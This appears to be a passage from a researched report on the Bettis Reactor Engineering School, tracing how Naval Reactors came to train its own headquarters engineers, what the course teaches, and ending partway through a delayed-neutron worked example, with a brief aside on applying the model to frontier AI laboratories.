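# The Bettis Reactor Engineering School and government-directed training of naval nuclear engineers

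## What are Naval Reactors and its contractor laboratories, and whom do they train?

The Bettis Reactor Engineering School (the Bettis school) is a six-month, graduate-level course in nuclear engineering at a laboratory near Pittsburgh. It prepares engineers for Naval Reactors, the joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy that directs nuclear propulsion for American warships. These engineers work at headquarters in Washington, where they review and approve the design, operation and maintenance of reactors that other people design, build and run. Many of those people work for private companies, as does the laboratory's staff.

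Naval Reactors has a headquarters staff of roughly 500, according to the U.S. Navy's *Naval Reactors Engineer* recruiting page. At the end of 2025, the fleet it oversees included 69 submarines and 12 aircraft carriers, according to the office's own annual report, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026). Federal law makes Naval Reactors responsible for every stage of a naval reactor's life, from research and design to final disposal, and for selecting, training and assigning people. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, the wider organisation that Naval Reactors heads, says in its public overview (2025) that headquarters makes all major technical decisions, sets the standards and specifications for all work, and keeps its own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards. The fleet has steamed more than 179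 million miles on nuclear power (American Nuclear Society, *Access anywhere, anytime*, 2026), and the programme reports no reactor accident in its history, though it is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to training.

The office belongs to two departments because a 1946 law gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, sole responsibility for developing atomic energy. The Navy could build a submarine but could not develop a reactor for it alone. In August 1948 it created a nuclear power branch, Code 390, under Captain Hyman Rickover, who soon also became a branch chief inside the Commission. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), written by two Commission historians with full access to the records, describes how Rickover used both posts. He could draft a Commission letter asking the Navy to act and then draft the Navy's approval, but he still had to persuade a superior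 on each side to sign, which often took weeks. The Department of Energy later inherited the Commission's role, and the director of Naval Reactors still holds a post in both that department and the Navy.

### Company laboratories under government direction

Most of the technical work happens at two laboratories, the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory in West Mifflin, Pennsylvania, and the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory near Schenectady, New York. Both work only on naval propulsion, and together they employ nearly 8,000 people, about sixteen times the headquarters staff. The Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* page lists Bettis as lead designer of the reactor plant for the Ford-class aircraft carriers and Knolls as lead for the Virginia-class and Columbia-class submarines.

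Bettis and Knolls are contractor laboratories. The government owns the sites, and a private company manages them and employs the staff. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* page traces this form of contract to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, which needed scientists and industrial skill faster than the civil service could supply them. According to a Department of Energy guide to these contracts, the founding idea was that contractors would carry out the agency's own mission in place of civil servants.

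Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer, signed a preliminary version of the first Bettis contract in December 1948 and the full version in July 1949. Nobody could yet list the tasks involved, since no official in either agency had ever designed a reactor. James Ramey, a young Commission attorney, therefore stopped trying to define each side's obligations and drafted a general promise to work "in a spirit of partnership and friendly cooperation". It was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which the government repays the company's costs and adds a fee set in advance. For the 1950 fiscal year, the parties estimated costs at $2,431,430 and set the fee at $121,570, about 5 percent. The fee would stay the same even if the actual costs differed from the estimate.

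A contract of this kind spares the company much of the risk of an unknown technology, but the quality of the engineering then depends almost entirely on later supervision. Rickover preferred this arrangement. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he thought that a written contract guaranteed nothing and that only its enforcement mattered. He called himself the "customer", meaning someone whose demands the seller had to satisfy. In September 1949, he bypassed the Westinghouse manager at Bettis and complained to the company's senior operating vice-president. He said that the laboratory was asking for about twice as much money for research as for engineering, and that he could find no real schedule. Bettis was supposed to build a working submarine reactor, and he did not want it to drift into open-ended study.

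Supervision on these terms requires government staff who can follow the technical argument. Rickover's headquarters had no drawing boards or test equipment. Its engineers directed and questioned the contractors' work and checked that data and components arrived on time and in usable form. Hewlett and Duncan report that Rickover regarded this as a job for engineers rather than administrators. That view leads easily to the conclusion that the government must take charge of its engineers' education, and by 1950 the Commission had opened a school at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that taught government and company engineers together.

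In 1950 Rickover also contracted with General Electric, which ran Knolls, to adapt a liquid-metal-cooled reactor for use at sea. Westinghouse and General Electric were commercial rivals, and Westinghouse's president, Gwilym Price, had feared that General Electric already held the competitive edge in atomic energy. Today Fluor Marine Propulsion, a subsidiary of the engineering firm Fluor, runs both laboratories. It took over from Bechtel in October 2018, and the government has since extended its contract through 2028, according to Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*. In October 2026 the Navy added work worth $2.41 billion, again for costs plus a fixed fee. Obando (2026), in *Fluor subsidiary nabs $2.4B Navy nuclear contract*, reports that 47 percent of the work will take place in Pittsburgh, 45 percent in Schenectady and the rest in Idaho Falls, where the programme examines spent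 fuel.

Engineers can stay in their jobs when the contractor changes. When Fluor replaced Bechtel, the Navy's ship-systems command, NAVSEA, announced a handover of about three months to give the existing workforce stability and keep the work going. The government kept the sites, the technical standards and the headquarters that sets those standards.

### How the reactor drives the ship

American nuclear warships use pressurised-water reactors. Uranium atoms split in the reactor core and release heat. Pumps move water through the core in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The hot water then flows through a steam generator, where it heats a second loop of water across a metal boundary. The water in the second loop is at lower pressure, so it boils. The steam spins one set of turbines to turn the propellers and another to make electricity, then condenses and returns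 to the steam generator. The two loops never mix, which keeps radioactivity out of the turbines. No step needs air, so a submarine can stay submerged for as long as its food lasts.

The plant is difficult to divide among specialists, mainly because the water in the first loop both carries heat away and slows down the neutrons that split the uranium. Without that slowing, the chain reaction would die out. Warmer water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so in a well-designed core the reaction weakens as the water heats up and strengthens as it cools, without anyone touching a control. This feedback helps explain why the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program can describe its reactors as inherently stable and able to handle changes in operation without immediate action by the crew. It also means that an engineer who changes the water flow to improve cooling changes the nuclear physics and the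 behaviour of the controls.

Reactor design also requires expertise in materials, water chemistry and shielding. The fuel and the steel vessel around it must withstand radiation, sharp changes of temperature and, in a warship, the shock of battle. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Rickover's staff were surprised by how little anyone knew about water's effects on metals in a reactor. A change in the water's temperature, flow or composition could leave deposits that carried radioactivity to outer parts of the plant, fouled the surfaces that transfer heat, and made moving parts stick. Shielding must fit in a cramped hull and protect a crew that lives a few steps from the core.

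In 1949, Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, was doing the early design work, and its engineers spent months trying to settle the size of the core. Rickover pressed them for an answer because the design of hundreds of other components depended on it. Harold Etherington, who led the group, would not commit to a size until he had resolved the conflicting requirements. Anyone with the authority to approve such a design must be able to trace how a change in the physics affects heat transfer, then structures and materials, and then control.

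### Operators and design engineers

Naval Reactors trains people for two different jobs. Accounts of "nuclear Navy training" usually cover only the larger group, the sailors and officers who operate reactors aboard ship. Their training began at Bettis, where the first crew of USS *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear-powered submarine, reported in July 1952, two and a half years before the ship went to sea. The first formal Nuclear Power School followed at New London, Connecticut, in January 1956, with a pilot course for six officers and fourteen enlisted men, according to the Naval Nuclear Power Training Command's *History*. After periods in Maryland, California and Florida, the school settled in Charleston, South Carolina, at the end of the 1990s. The command there, which also runs a preparatory school for enlisted sailors, has more than 3,600 students and 480 staff.

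Enlisted recruits now start at the preparatory school, where they study mathematics and practise on equipment. They then spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School, studying subjects such as thermodynamics, reactor principles and radiation at first-year college level. Officers, who already hold degrees, take a 24-week graduate-level version that adds electrical engineering and reactor dynamics. Both groups then do 24 weeks of practical training, either on ships moored at Charleston or at a prototype, a land-based naval reactor plant, in West Milton, New York. They stand watch under instruction and rehearse accidents. They must qualify on a working reactor before joining a ship, and then qualify again on that ship's plant. By the end of 2024 the programme had trained more than 158,000 operators.

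Rickover's rule for this training was that operators must understand both what action to take and why. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told a Senate subcommittee that as director he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, a practice that goes back to Rickover. Officers must later take a headquarters examination before they can serve as a ship's engineer, and future commanding officers take a further course at headquarters.

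On the operating side, the government already holds its own people and contractor employees to the same syllabus and tests. Mueller and colleagues note that civilians assigned to a prototype for training must pass the same six-month course at Nuclear Power School as military personnel. The senior supervisor on each prototype shift works for the contractor and is responsible for the quality of all the training the crew gives. Candidates for that post must pass several eight-hour written examinations and a series of oral ones.

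The Bettis school serves the much smaller group at headquarters. According to the U.S. Navy, its graduates join the staff that reviews and approves the design, operation and maintenance of nearly 100 reactors, and their work ranges from reactor physics and materials to pumps, valves and shielding. Operators run the plant as it is, in ordinary conditions and in emergencies, while headquarters engineers judge whether the plant, or a proposed change to it, is sound before it reaches operators. An operator's mistake endangers one ship, but a design flaw that the engineers miss can appear in every ship of a class, such as the 22 Virginia-class submarines the Navy had in service at the end of 2024.

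The Navy publishes the sites, course lengths and totals for the operators' schools, but far less is available on the Bettis school. Any account of the Bettis school's influence therefore rests partly on inference from how Naval Reactors works.

That way of working might also apply to artificial intelligence. Frontier AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or institutes that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose a government ran an AI project through several of them, with the companies employing the staff and the government making the major technical decisions. It would be more like Naval Reactors in 1950, when rival firms at Bettis and Knolls pursued different designs, than Naval Reactors today, when a single contractor runs both. Could one course, set by the government and taken by engineers from every laboratory, give them all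 the same safety standard?

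## How did the government come to run its own schooling for reactor engineers?

The government began teaching reactor engineering because hardly anyone else could. In 1946 most people who understood reactors worked for the Manhattan Project, and their work was secret, so anyone who wanted to learn the subject had to go to a government site. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's account of Rickover's time there, colleges barely taught the subject and published books barely covered it. The Naval Submarine League writes that the knowledge needed to draw usable power from a reactor was scattered through classified files.

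### The Oak Ridge group of 1946

In April 1946 the Manhattan Project invited the Navy and several large companies to send people to Oak Ridge to help with an experimental power-producing reactor under the chemist Farrington Daniels (U.S. Naval Institute, 1970). Captain Albert Mumma proposed most of the names. He headed the machinery design division of the Bureau of Ships, the Navy office in charge of designing and building vessels. He cared more about building lasting technical competence in the bureau than about preparing people for one short project.

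The Navy sent five officers and three civilians. Rickover, the most senior, had a master's degree in electrical engineering and had run the bureau's electrical section during the war, keeping design decisions in Washington while most other sections passed them to the field. Mumma had suggested another captain to lead the group, and officers who shared his outlook expected Rickover to fight for nuclear power at the expense of the bureau's other work. Admiral Earle Mills sent Rickover anyway but, as a concession, did not put him in charge of the others.

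There was little organised teaching at first, and over the summer the officers read documents and went to informal lectures. In the autumn the laboratory's new training school began formal courses, which it had intended for scientists with doctorates. According to ORNL, Rickover would tell his instructors he was an idiot and ask them to teach him as one. One instructor was the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who helped him set up a second school four years later. Engineers from Westinghouse, General Electric and the machinery maker Allis-Chalmers were also at Oak Ridge for the Daniels project, and several of them later worked on the nuclear submarine. So government and company engineers were learning the subject in the same place two years before Code 390 existed.

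Rickover soon took control of the naval group in practice. The Army officers who ran Oak Ridge let him write the periodic reports on which the other officers' promotions depended. He did not believe that anyone could pick up nuclear engineering by "osmosis", so he made the group study it systematically. At least one member enrolled in each course and at least one attended each lecture, and they wrote up what they had learned for the others, in good English and with the technical details correct. If a symposium included a dozen papers, the group summarised all twelve. Members often found while writing that they had not understood something and had to study it further.

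The method produced a realistic forecast. In April 1946 the bureau had assumed that putting atomic power into a ship would take at least four or five years. By November Rickover's estimate was five to eight years, and he had identified shielding and new materials as two of the main obstacles. According to *History of Naval Reactors*, by NR-HA, an association of the office's former staff and supporters, the land-based prototype of the *Nautilus* plant first sustained a chain reaction in March 1953, a little over six years after Rickover's estimate.

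Few Navy leaders were interested in the Oak Ridge group's work. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), an officer who spent a week with the group recalls that his superiors warned him against taking too much interest in Rickover. The Navy's priority in 1947 was to get nuclear weapons onto its aircraft carriers. The group broke up, and when the bureau created Code 390 in August 1948, only three of its members besides Rickover still worked there.

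### Self-study and a course at MIT

Rickover needed a kind of staff that the bureau was no longer trying to produce. After the war, senior officers such as Mills and Mumma concluded that the Navy's ships had become too varied and complex to design from Washington. They wanted shipyards and field offices to do most of the design work while headquarters issued directives and approved general plans. Under this system, an engineering officer did technical work when young and moved into administration as he rose. Rickover accepted that other organisations would design the reactors, but he wanted people at headquarters who could control the design and would remain engineers throughout their careers.

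Rickover's first new officers were three lieutenant commanders, Robert Laney, Archie Kelley and Jack LaSpada, who had all done graduate work in naval construction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He gave them the same sort of tasks he had set at Oak Ridge: surveying special materials, summarising technical papers and criticising other reactor projects. He also required each of them to follow a written plan of self-education, which he approved himself. It covered advanced textbooks in physics and engineering, special assignments, and visits to the Commission's sites. Excluding the visits, the plan took 854 hours, or about a year at 16 hours a week. The officers were soon helping with every part of Code 390's work as well.

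Hewlett and Duncan judge that self-study worked well enough for a few officers but could not supply the project with trained staff in the long run. Three Oak Ridge veterans closely supervised the newcomers while doing their own jobs, which could work only while the staff was very small. A university could take on some of this work.

In January 1949 Rickover sent two of the Oak Ridge veterans, Louis Roddis and Raymond Dick, to discuss with the MIT faculty adding nuclear engineering to the graduate programme that naval officers already attended there. They came back with a proposal that all the naval students take a survey course in nuclear physics and that selected graduates stay for another year of advanced physics and engineering. The advanced course began in June 1949.

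Rickover treated the MIT students as part of his staff. He checked their progress, took an interest in their theses because he expected to use the results, and drew on their reports when he proposed changes to the curriculum. Most of the officers from the first two years went on to responsible posts in the project, and some became his representatives at shipyards. According to Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)*, a paper on how the office manages its personnel, the prospect of graduate study also attracted officers to the programme.

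MIT's course was for naval officers, but Rickover also wanted civilians. Very few civilian engineers knew anything about nuclear technology, and the companies that would design and build the plants faced the same shortage.

### The Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology

Rickover's answer was a new school at Oak Ridge, modelled loosely on the one he had attended in 1946. He insisted that it teach more reactor technology and less nuclear physics than the earlier courses, which had suited scientists who wanted to understand the atomic nucleus. An engineer directing the construction of a submarine reactor also had to understand its cooling, materials and shielding. Weinberg, by then the laboratory's research director, helped plan the school, and the first class began in March 1950.

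Accounts differ on who founded the school. ORNL's *75 years of science and technology* names Rickover and Weinberg. *Reactor school closes* (Physics Today, 1965) credits a group that included Weinberg and the physicist Eugene Wigner, and leaves Rickover out. Hewlett and Duncan attribute the proposal and the emphasis on technology to Rickover. The accounts are compatible if Rickover created the demand and sent many of the students while the laboratory's scientists organised the teaching.

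The first class had 20 students, most of whom Rickover picked himself. They included former members of his wartime electrical section, five engineers from various parts of the Bureau of Ships, and several people he had met at companies that made electrical equipment. He also persuaded the Electric Boat Company, a submarine builder in Connecticut, to send two young engineers, arguing that the company would probably help build one of the first nuclear submarines. President Truman authorised the *Nautilus* in August, five months after the class began.

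For some students the course led to a career at headquarters. Harry Mandil, an electrical engineer, returned to the Navy as a civilian to take it, then led the development of new reactor systems for Rickover for more than a decade. Howard Marks left a naval shipyard for the school and stayed with the project for most of his working life. But the course was not yet required. Robert Panoff, who became one of Rickover's most influential assistants, skipped it because Code 390 needed him immediately to work on equipment for the first ships.

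Enrolment soon rose to 120. Within six years, 34 scientists and engineers sponsored by Rickover's office, Code 390, had completed the course, along with 22 people from other Navy offices and shipyards and 60 employees of contractors. Contractors' employees made up just over half of these 116 graduates. The school at full enrolment could take in more people than that in a single year, so most of its students probably had no direct connection with the naval project. The figures are also too low to account for ORNL's statement that Rickover shaped a syllabus used to train hundreds of naval officers at Oak Ridge, unless that number includes a longer period or other courses at the site.

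Rickover's branch was one part of the Commission's Division of Reactor Development, which was responsible for reactors of every kind. The school drew students so widely because he set it up in a Commission laboratory as a project of the whole division rather than his branch alone. Hewlett and Duncan describe the effect of this choice and leave his motives open, but the practical advantages are fairly clear. The teachers and the classified reports were already at Oak Ridge. The naval project also depended on companies whose engineers needed the same knowledge as his own staff, as the invitation to Electric Boat shows.

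Industry gained a supply of trained people years before it could have produced them itself. The Oak Ridge school, the naval laboratories, the equipment makers and the Navy's operator schools trained thousands of engineers and technicians. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that without them the civilian nuclear industry would probably not have grown as fast as it did in the 1960s. This is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, by historians who worked for the Commission. The Oak Ridge school trained only some of these people, nearly 1,000 over its whole life according to ORNL, but in 1950 the country had no comparable source of reactor engineers.

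Schooling also continued inside headquarters. As the work grew in the early 1950s, Code 390 had to hire people who had taken neither the MIT nor the Oak Ridge course. Rickover ordered his senior staff to teach these recruits reactor theory, shielding, elementary physics and mathematics. He brought in professors from universities around Washington and urged young engineers to take night classes in subjects as far from engineering as administrative law and public speaking. Clerks and secretaries had a course on nuclear terminology. Code 390's engineers also taught people elsewhere in the Bureau of Ships, from technicians to the chief of the bureau. Rickover's markups of his staff's draft letters also served partly as training.

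### New graduates instead of experienced engineers

Until the mid-1950s, all these courses were meant for engineers with some experience who needed to learn about reactors. The supply of such engineers began to run short just as the Navy's plans expanded. In 1955 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the new Chief of Naval Operations, announced that all future submarines would be nuclear-powered. By the end of that year, Rickover's office, now called Code 1500, had a list of fifteen reactor plants that were running, under development or proposed. Rickover intended headquarters to supervise all this work as closely as it had supervised the *Nautilus*, though some of his staff thought that was impossible.

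People were also leaving. Roddis, the last of the original Oak Ridge group on Rickover's staff, left in 1955, and Jack Kyger, the chemist who had led the technical groups, went to private industry. Some civilians made careers at headquarters, but many stayed only a few years. Naval officers had a particular reason to leave. Krahn explains that the Navy expected its engineering officers to rotate through several kinds of work, normally in tours of three to four years. Rickover thought nobody could master a nuclear assignment in that time and repeatedly won extensions for his officers, which ruined their chances of promotion. Officers who wanted to remain in the programme often had to resign from the Navy and continue as civilians, as David Leighton, one of the senior project officers, eventually did.

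For a while Code 1500 filled the gaps with engineers from other parts of the bureau and from industry. Rickover was dissatisfied with many of them because he thought they had worked too long in organisations where position and authority counted for more than technical ability in settling engineering questions. His staff found it very difficult to "re-educate" them.

In 1956 Rickover therefore began to recruit most of his technical staff from the better engineering schools through the Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps, which prepares university students for commissions. He called these graduates "unspoiled" because neither the Navy nor a large company had yet taught them its habits. They also owed the Navy a period of service. Hewlett and Duncan observe that this made them more likely to put up with the ten-hour days and Saturday work that were normal at headquarters.

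John Crawford, who attended the first advanced course at MIT and was deputy manager of Naval Reactors from 1960 to 1963, gives a later date. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, he writes that almost all the officers who specialised in engineering came through MIT until about 1960, when the number of volunteers dropped sharply and the office turned to graduates in the top tenth of their engineering and science classes. Crawford was describing officers, while Hewlett and Duncan were describing the technical staff in general. The change most likely started in 1956 and took several years to complete. Krahn's account supports this. He writes that by the start of the 1960s headquarters had committed itself to "home-grown talent" and avoided hiring experienced people from outside.

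The new policy made schooling much more important. Laney and his colleagues had arrived with graduate degrees and years of service as engineering officers, and Mandil had already worked for Rickover during the war. They had to add nuclear knowledge to a profession they already practised. A 22-year-old with a bachelor's degree still had most of the profession to learn, and within a few years might be reviewing the work of experienced designers at Westinghouse or General Electric. According to Krahn, once the office had decided to develop its own engineers, it recognised that even excellent recruits needed a comprehensive programme of education. A steady intake of graduates also required a course that ran regularly, rather than private study or occasional lectures in the office.

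Rickover's preference for unspoiled recruits also carried a risk. Engineers who have worked elsewhere can compare one organisation's methods with another's, and a staff made up almost entirely of people trained from the start in one office loses much of that ability. Naval Reactors made a few exceptions, hiring some outstanding engineers from its contractors to fill particular gaps, such as reactor physics. Still, the policy generally gave whoever designed the training great influence over how headquarters staff would think.

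### The founding of the Bettis school

No known primary source gives the year the Bettis school opened, so the date can only be estimated roughly. Hewlett and Duncan's history runs to 1962, and its closing summary of Rickover's training efforts mentions MIT, Oak Ridge and dozens of office courses but no school at Bettis. The omission suggests a later date, although historians of such a large programme could easily have passed over a small course. NR-HA's timeline gives the month the MIT course began but has no entry for the Bettis school.

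Accounts from people who worked at headquarters suggest that the school was open by the early 1980s. Krahn, who was on the headquarters staff from 1979 to 1983 according to NR-HA's catalogue entry for his 1996 paper, describes the school as a settled part of an engineer's first years. According to NR-HA's history, headquarters engineers share a background of postgraduate courses provided by the Bettis laboratory. Most of that history's text comes from Rickover's final testimony to Congress in 1982, though the association has since updated parts of it. The school therefore probably opened between the late 1950s and the early 1980s. The 1960s seem most likely, because headquarters came to depend then on recruits with no nuclear experience, but this is inferred from the need for a school rather than from a record of its opening.

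The reasons for such a school are better documented than its date. Krahn calls Naval Reactors' close supervision "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" he attributes to the rest of the Department of Energy. Technical direction requires a headquarters staff as capable as the contractors' best people. Krahn writes that without that ability, the office would depend too heavily on the laboratories' proposals and could not spot their weaknesses or force them to improve. NR-HA gives the same explanation, but it lists Krahn's paper among its references, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

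It is less clear why Naval Reactors stopped sending people to Oak Ridge, but by the 1960s the school there no longer served Rickover's original purpose. An announcement in Physics Today's *Reactor Technology* (1964) describes a twelve-month programme in supervising reactor operations and evaluating hazards, open to engineers from the United States and abroad. Headquarters engineers instead had to judge designs, which were military secrets that an instructor could not discuss in front of foreign students. A year was also a long time to train a recruit whose first tour, by Krahn's account, might last as little as two years.

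Bettis had none of these drawbacks. Its engineers designed naval reactors and already held the necessary clearances. They also had teaching experience, since staff from Bettis and Knolls had given the crews of the first two nuclear submarines most of their training. A school there could teach from current naval designs, and its course could be half as long.

The Commission closed the Oak Ridge school in 1965, after fifteen years and more than a thousand students. According to Physics Today, it gave three reasons. Universities in the United States and abroad had become better able to offer master's degrees and doctorates in nuclear engineering. Atomic energy agencies in several other countries had set up similar schools. Foreign students were finding it harder to pay for their training at Oak Ridge. The Commission had itself encouraged the first of these changes, for example through a programme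 of equipment grants for engineering and the physical sciences, announced to universities in 1956.

None of the three reasons concerns the Navy, so the closure does not explain the founding of the Bettis school, which may already have been open by then. But the closure shows that the original argument for government schooling had weakened. In 1946 and 1950 the government taught reactor engineering because there was almost nowhere else to learn it. By 1965 the Commission was satisfied that universities could teach the subject, and it withdrew from its general course. Naval Reactors could have hired people with the new degrees, but it kept educating its own engineers. A shortage of university courses cannot explain that decision, but the need for secrecy, the preference for young recruits and the wish for a staff able to challenge its contractors all remained.

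The school was still running in February 2024, when five engineers who had just completed it spent two weeks at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard in Washington State (Maxfield, 2024, *Shipyard hosts Naval Reactors employees during two-week orientation program for new engineers*).

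## What does the Bettis school teach, to whom, and under whose control?

On the U.S. Navy's current published schedule, a new officer bound for headquarters reaches the Bettis school after about sixteen weeks of other training. The officer spends five weeks at Officer Development School in Newport, Rhode Island, for a general introduction to an officer's duties, then nine weeks in instruction at headquarters in Washington and two weeks at a Nuclear Power Training Unit, where sailors learn to run a reactor. After six months at Bettis, graduates spend about three weeks at a shipyard in Newport News, Virginia, or Bremerton, Washington. They then start work at headquarters in a supervised junior post and must continue their education for another six months. The commitment lasts five years, and most of a year passes before an engineer takes up a regular post.

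The school can assume that its students know a good deal of mathematics, because applicants need a year of calculus, a year of calculus-based physics, and at least a B in every technical course. Krahn describes three largely technical interviews with senior headquarters staff from different divisions, followed by a final interview with the director. A candidate might have to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics. The interviewers had no set questions, and they most valued intelligence, forcefulness and common sense. Applicants don't need to know anything about reactors, so the training has to teach them.

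### How the route has changed

The U.S. Navy's *Setting the standard in nuclear reactor research and regulation Naval Reactors Engineer*, an older recruiting page archived in 2012, gives a longer period at headquarters and omits the shipyard. The U.S. Navy's *Setting the standard in nuclear reactor research and regulation* (2018), a brochure, repeats the same durations almost word for word. It may reuse the old text, so it is weak evidence of what officers were doing in 2018. Krahn's account, which probably reflects his own years at headquarters around 1980, puts the practical training after Bettis.

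| Stage | Krahn, around 1980 | U.S. Navy, archived 2012 | U.S. Navy, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, before Bettis | 6 to 12 months, including a six-month course | 4 to 5 months | 9 weeks |
| Time at a reactor plant | 3 weeks, after Bettis | 2 weeks, before Bettis | 2 weeks, before Bettis |
| Bettis school | length not given | 6 months | 6 months |
| Shipyard | 2 weeks, after Bettis | not listed | about 3 weeks, after Bettis |

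The Bettis course has lasted six months since at least 2012, while the time at headquarters beforehand has roughly halved. In Krahn's day, senior staff taught the headquarters course themselves, set homework and gave tests. Engineers therefore arrived at Bettis knowing the basic technology and having worked in the office that would later rely on their judgement. The current nine weeks at headquarters cannot cover as much. The six months of continuing education at the end of the current route may have taken over part of the old course, but the Navy does not describe what that education contains.

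The order of the stages may matter too. Krahn writes that three weeks of shift work at a prototype gave engineers a "feel" for how a reactor runs. Those engineers had already studied the theory and could interpret the instrument readings. Officers on the current route see the plant first, which gives them a concrete example to relate the equations to but probably limits how much they can understand at the time.

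These recruiting pages cover only officers. The Naval Postgraduate School's entry rules show that civilians at headquarters also attend the Bettis school, but no public page describes their route. They presumably skip Newport and otherwise follow much the same path.

### The courses

The Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, offers a distance-learning master's degree to Bettis graduates. Its catalogue therefore has to list what they studied at Bettis. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Naval Reactors-Mechanical/Electrical Engineering Program* names four taught courses and a design project. It gives only titles and numbers, but the subjects are standard in engineering.

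The mathematics course (200) prepares students for all the others. Heat spreading through a fuel element, neutrons spreading through a core and a pipe vibrating after a shock all follow partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies from place to place. Students who learn to solve these equations can use them in each of the later courses.

Applied structural mechanics (340) deals with whether metal parts will hold. The vessel around the core contains hot water under high pressure. If colder water suddenly enters, it cools the inner surface of the steel, but the hot metal behind keeps that surface from shrinking freely, which puts it in tension. An engineer has to calculate that stress, add it to the stress from the pressure, and judge whether a small crack would grow as the plant heats and cools over its life.

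Heat transfer and fluid flow (350) helps determine how much power a core can safely produce. Small steam bubbles forming on hot metal carry heat away well, but above a certain rate of heating they merge into a film that insulates the metal, and its temperature can jump by hundreds of degrees. Designers therefore have to find the hottest spot in the core, which an average would not show, and keep it well below the limit.

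Reactor dynamics, control and safeguards (360) covers how a reactor's power changes from moment to moment, how rods and instruments control it, and what happens when something fails. "Safeguards" here almost certainly means protection against accidents, as it did in older American reactor engineering. The word now usually means inspections to stop the diversion of nuclear material into weapons.

The postgraduate school lists only the courses it counts towards its own degrees, so the full syllabus is wider. Krahn's list also includes nuclear physics, materials science, statistics, radiological engineering and core neutronics (calculating how neutrons behave throughout the reactor core). In *Bettis Labs Education as a NR Engineer*, an online thread started by a prospective student (Llewellyon, 2012), one reply listed the courses and another mentioned a fairly new one in electrical engineering.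 The replies were anonymous, but the list closely matches Krahn's and the official catalogue. The main subjects seem to have changed little in thirty years.

The Bettis curriculum also overlaps with what operators learn. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Nuclear Operations Program*, a recruiting page from the joint organisation of Bettis and Knolls, lists the subjects taught at Nuclear Power School. Both schools teach mathematics, materials, heat transfer and fluid flow, and reactor dynamics. The operators' course adds chemistry and plant operations, while the Bettis school adds structural mechanics and the design project.

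### The design project

The reactor and power plant design project (370) brings the other courses together. According to Krahn, students received performance specifications at the start and had to design a naval reactor core that met them. They began with the mechanical design, then calculated heat and water flow, and finished with a safety analysis. The design also had to satisfy Naval Reactors' normal safety requirements. For example, Krahn says the reactor had to shut down safely even with one control rod stuck out of the core.

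Control rods contain material that absorbs neutrons. Pulling them out lets the chain reaction grow, and pushing them all in stops it. Under the stuck-rod rule, a student has to assume that the most effective rod has jammed all the way out, and then show that the rest can still stop the reaction, even when the water is cold and the core is at its most reactive.

This rule affects the whole design. Suppose a student adds fuel so that the core will last longer. The extra fuel makes the reaction harder to stop, so the core may need more rods or stronger ones. More rods mean more openings in the top of the pressure vessel, which is a structural problem. Moving the rods also changes where in the core the power is concentrated, so the student has to recalculate the hottest spot. Conflicts of this kind kept Argonne's engineers from settling the size of a core in 1949.

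The project gives future headquarters engineers brief experience of designing to a specification and defending the result before they return to Washington, where they approve specifications and question other people's designs. There is no public information on whether students work alone or in teams, how the school marks the project, or how many students fail.

### What the courses count for

The postgraduate school gives 16 credit hours for the four taught courses, which it places at its 3000 level, the lower of its two graduate levels. It accepts the design project in place of a thesis and counts it as another 16 hours. Marks earned at Bettis do not count toward the degree average.

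The rules for finishing the degree exist in two versions. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Naval Reactors* page prints both, one after the other:

- In one version, a mechanical engineering student takes 16 more hours, normally four courses over four quarters, with at least three at the advanced 4000 level. The Bettis project replaces the thesis.
- In the other, the student takes 20 more hours, all at the advanced level, in five courses over five quarters. The Bettis project only "partially" replaces the thesis.

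The 16-hour version is the current one, since it is the only version in the present Naval Postgraduate School catalogue. An older copy of the catalogue entry lists advanced courses, such as viscous flow, that belong with the 20-hour version. The four standard courses are now nanomaterials, vibrations, finite element methods (a way of calculating stresses by dividing an object into many small pieces) and machine learning for autonomous operations. A degree in electrical engineering takes longer, at least 28 quarter hours or about seven courses according to the school's *BRES* page, because the Bettis syllabus is mostly mechanical and nuclear.

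Other universities recognise the course. Old Dominion University, in Virginia, gives Bettis graduates 12 credit hours towards a master's degree in engineering management, though it gives the same credit to officers who have finished Nuclear Power School and prototype training. One of the replies to Llewellyon describes a similar arrangement with Penn State for a master's in nuclear engineering. These decisions are the only public outside judgements of the school's academic level, and they support the Navy's description of the course as graduate work.

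Naval Reactors does not require the master's degree. Officers meet its educational requirements when they finish at Bettis, and the Navy then gives them a personnel code, 5200, that records their training in reactor design.

### Delayed neutrons: a worked example

A calculation taught early in any course on reactor dynamics shows why one shared course might be useful. It uses round figures like those in open textbooks on water-cooled uranium reactors, not naval data.

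In a steady reactor, each generation of neutrons is the same size as the one before. Reactivity measures the departure from that balance. A reactivity of 0.001 means that each generation is about 0.1 percent larger than the last. Suppose that a neutron lasts 0.0001 seconds on average before it causes another fission or is lost. A tenth of a second then contains 1,000 generations, and 1.001 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 2.72, the number that mathematicians call *e*. The general formula is:

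growth time = neutron lifetime ÷ reactivity = 0.0001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 seconds

Power would grow by a factor of *e* every tenth of a second, or about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for any operator or control rod to counter.

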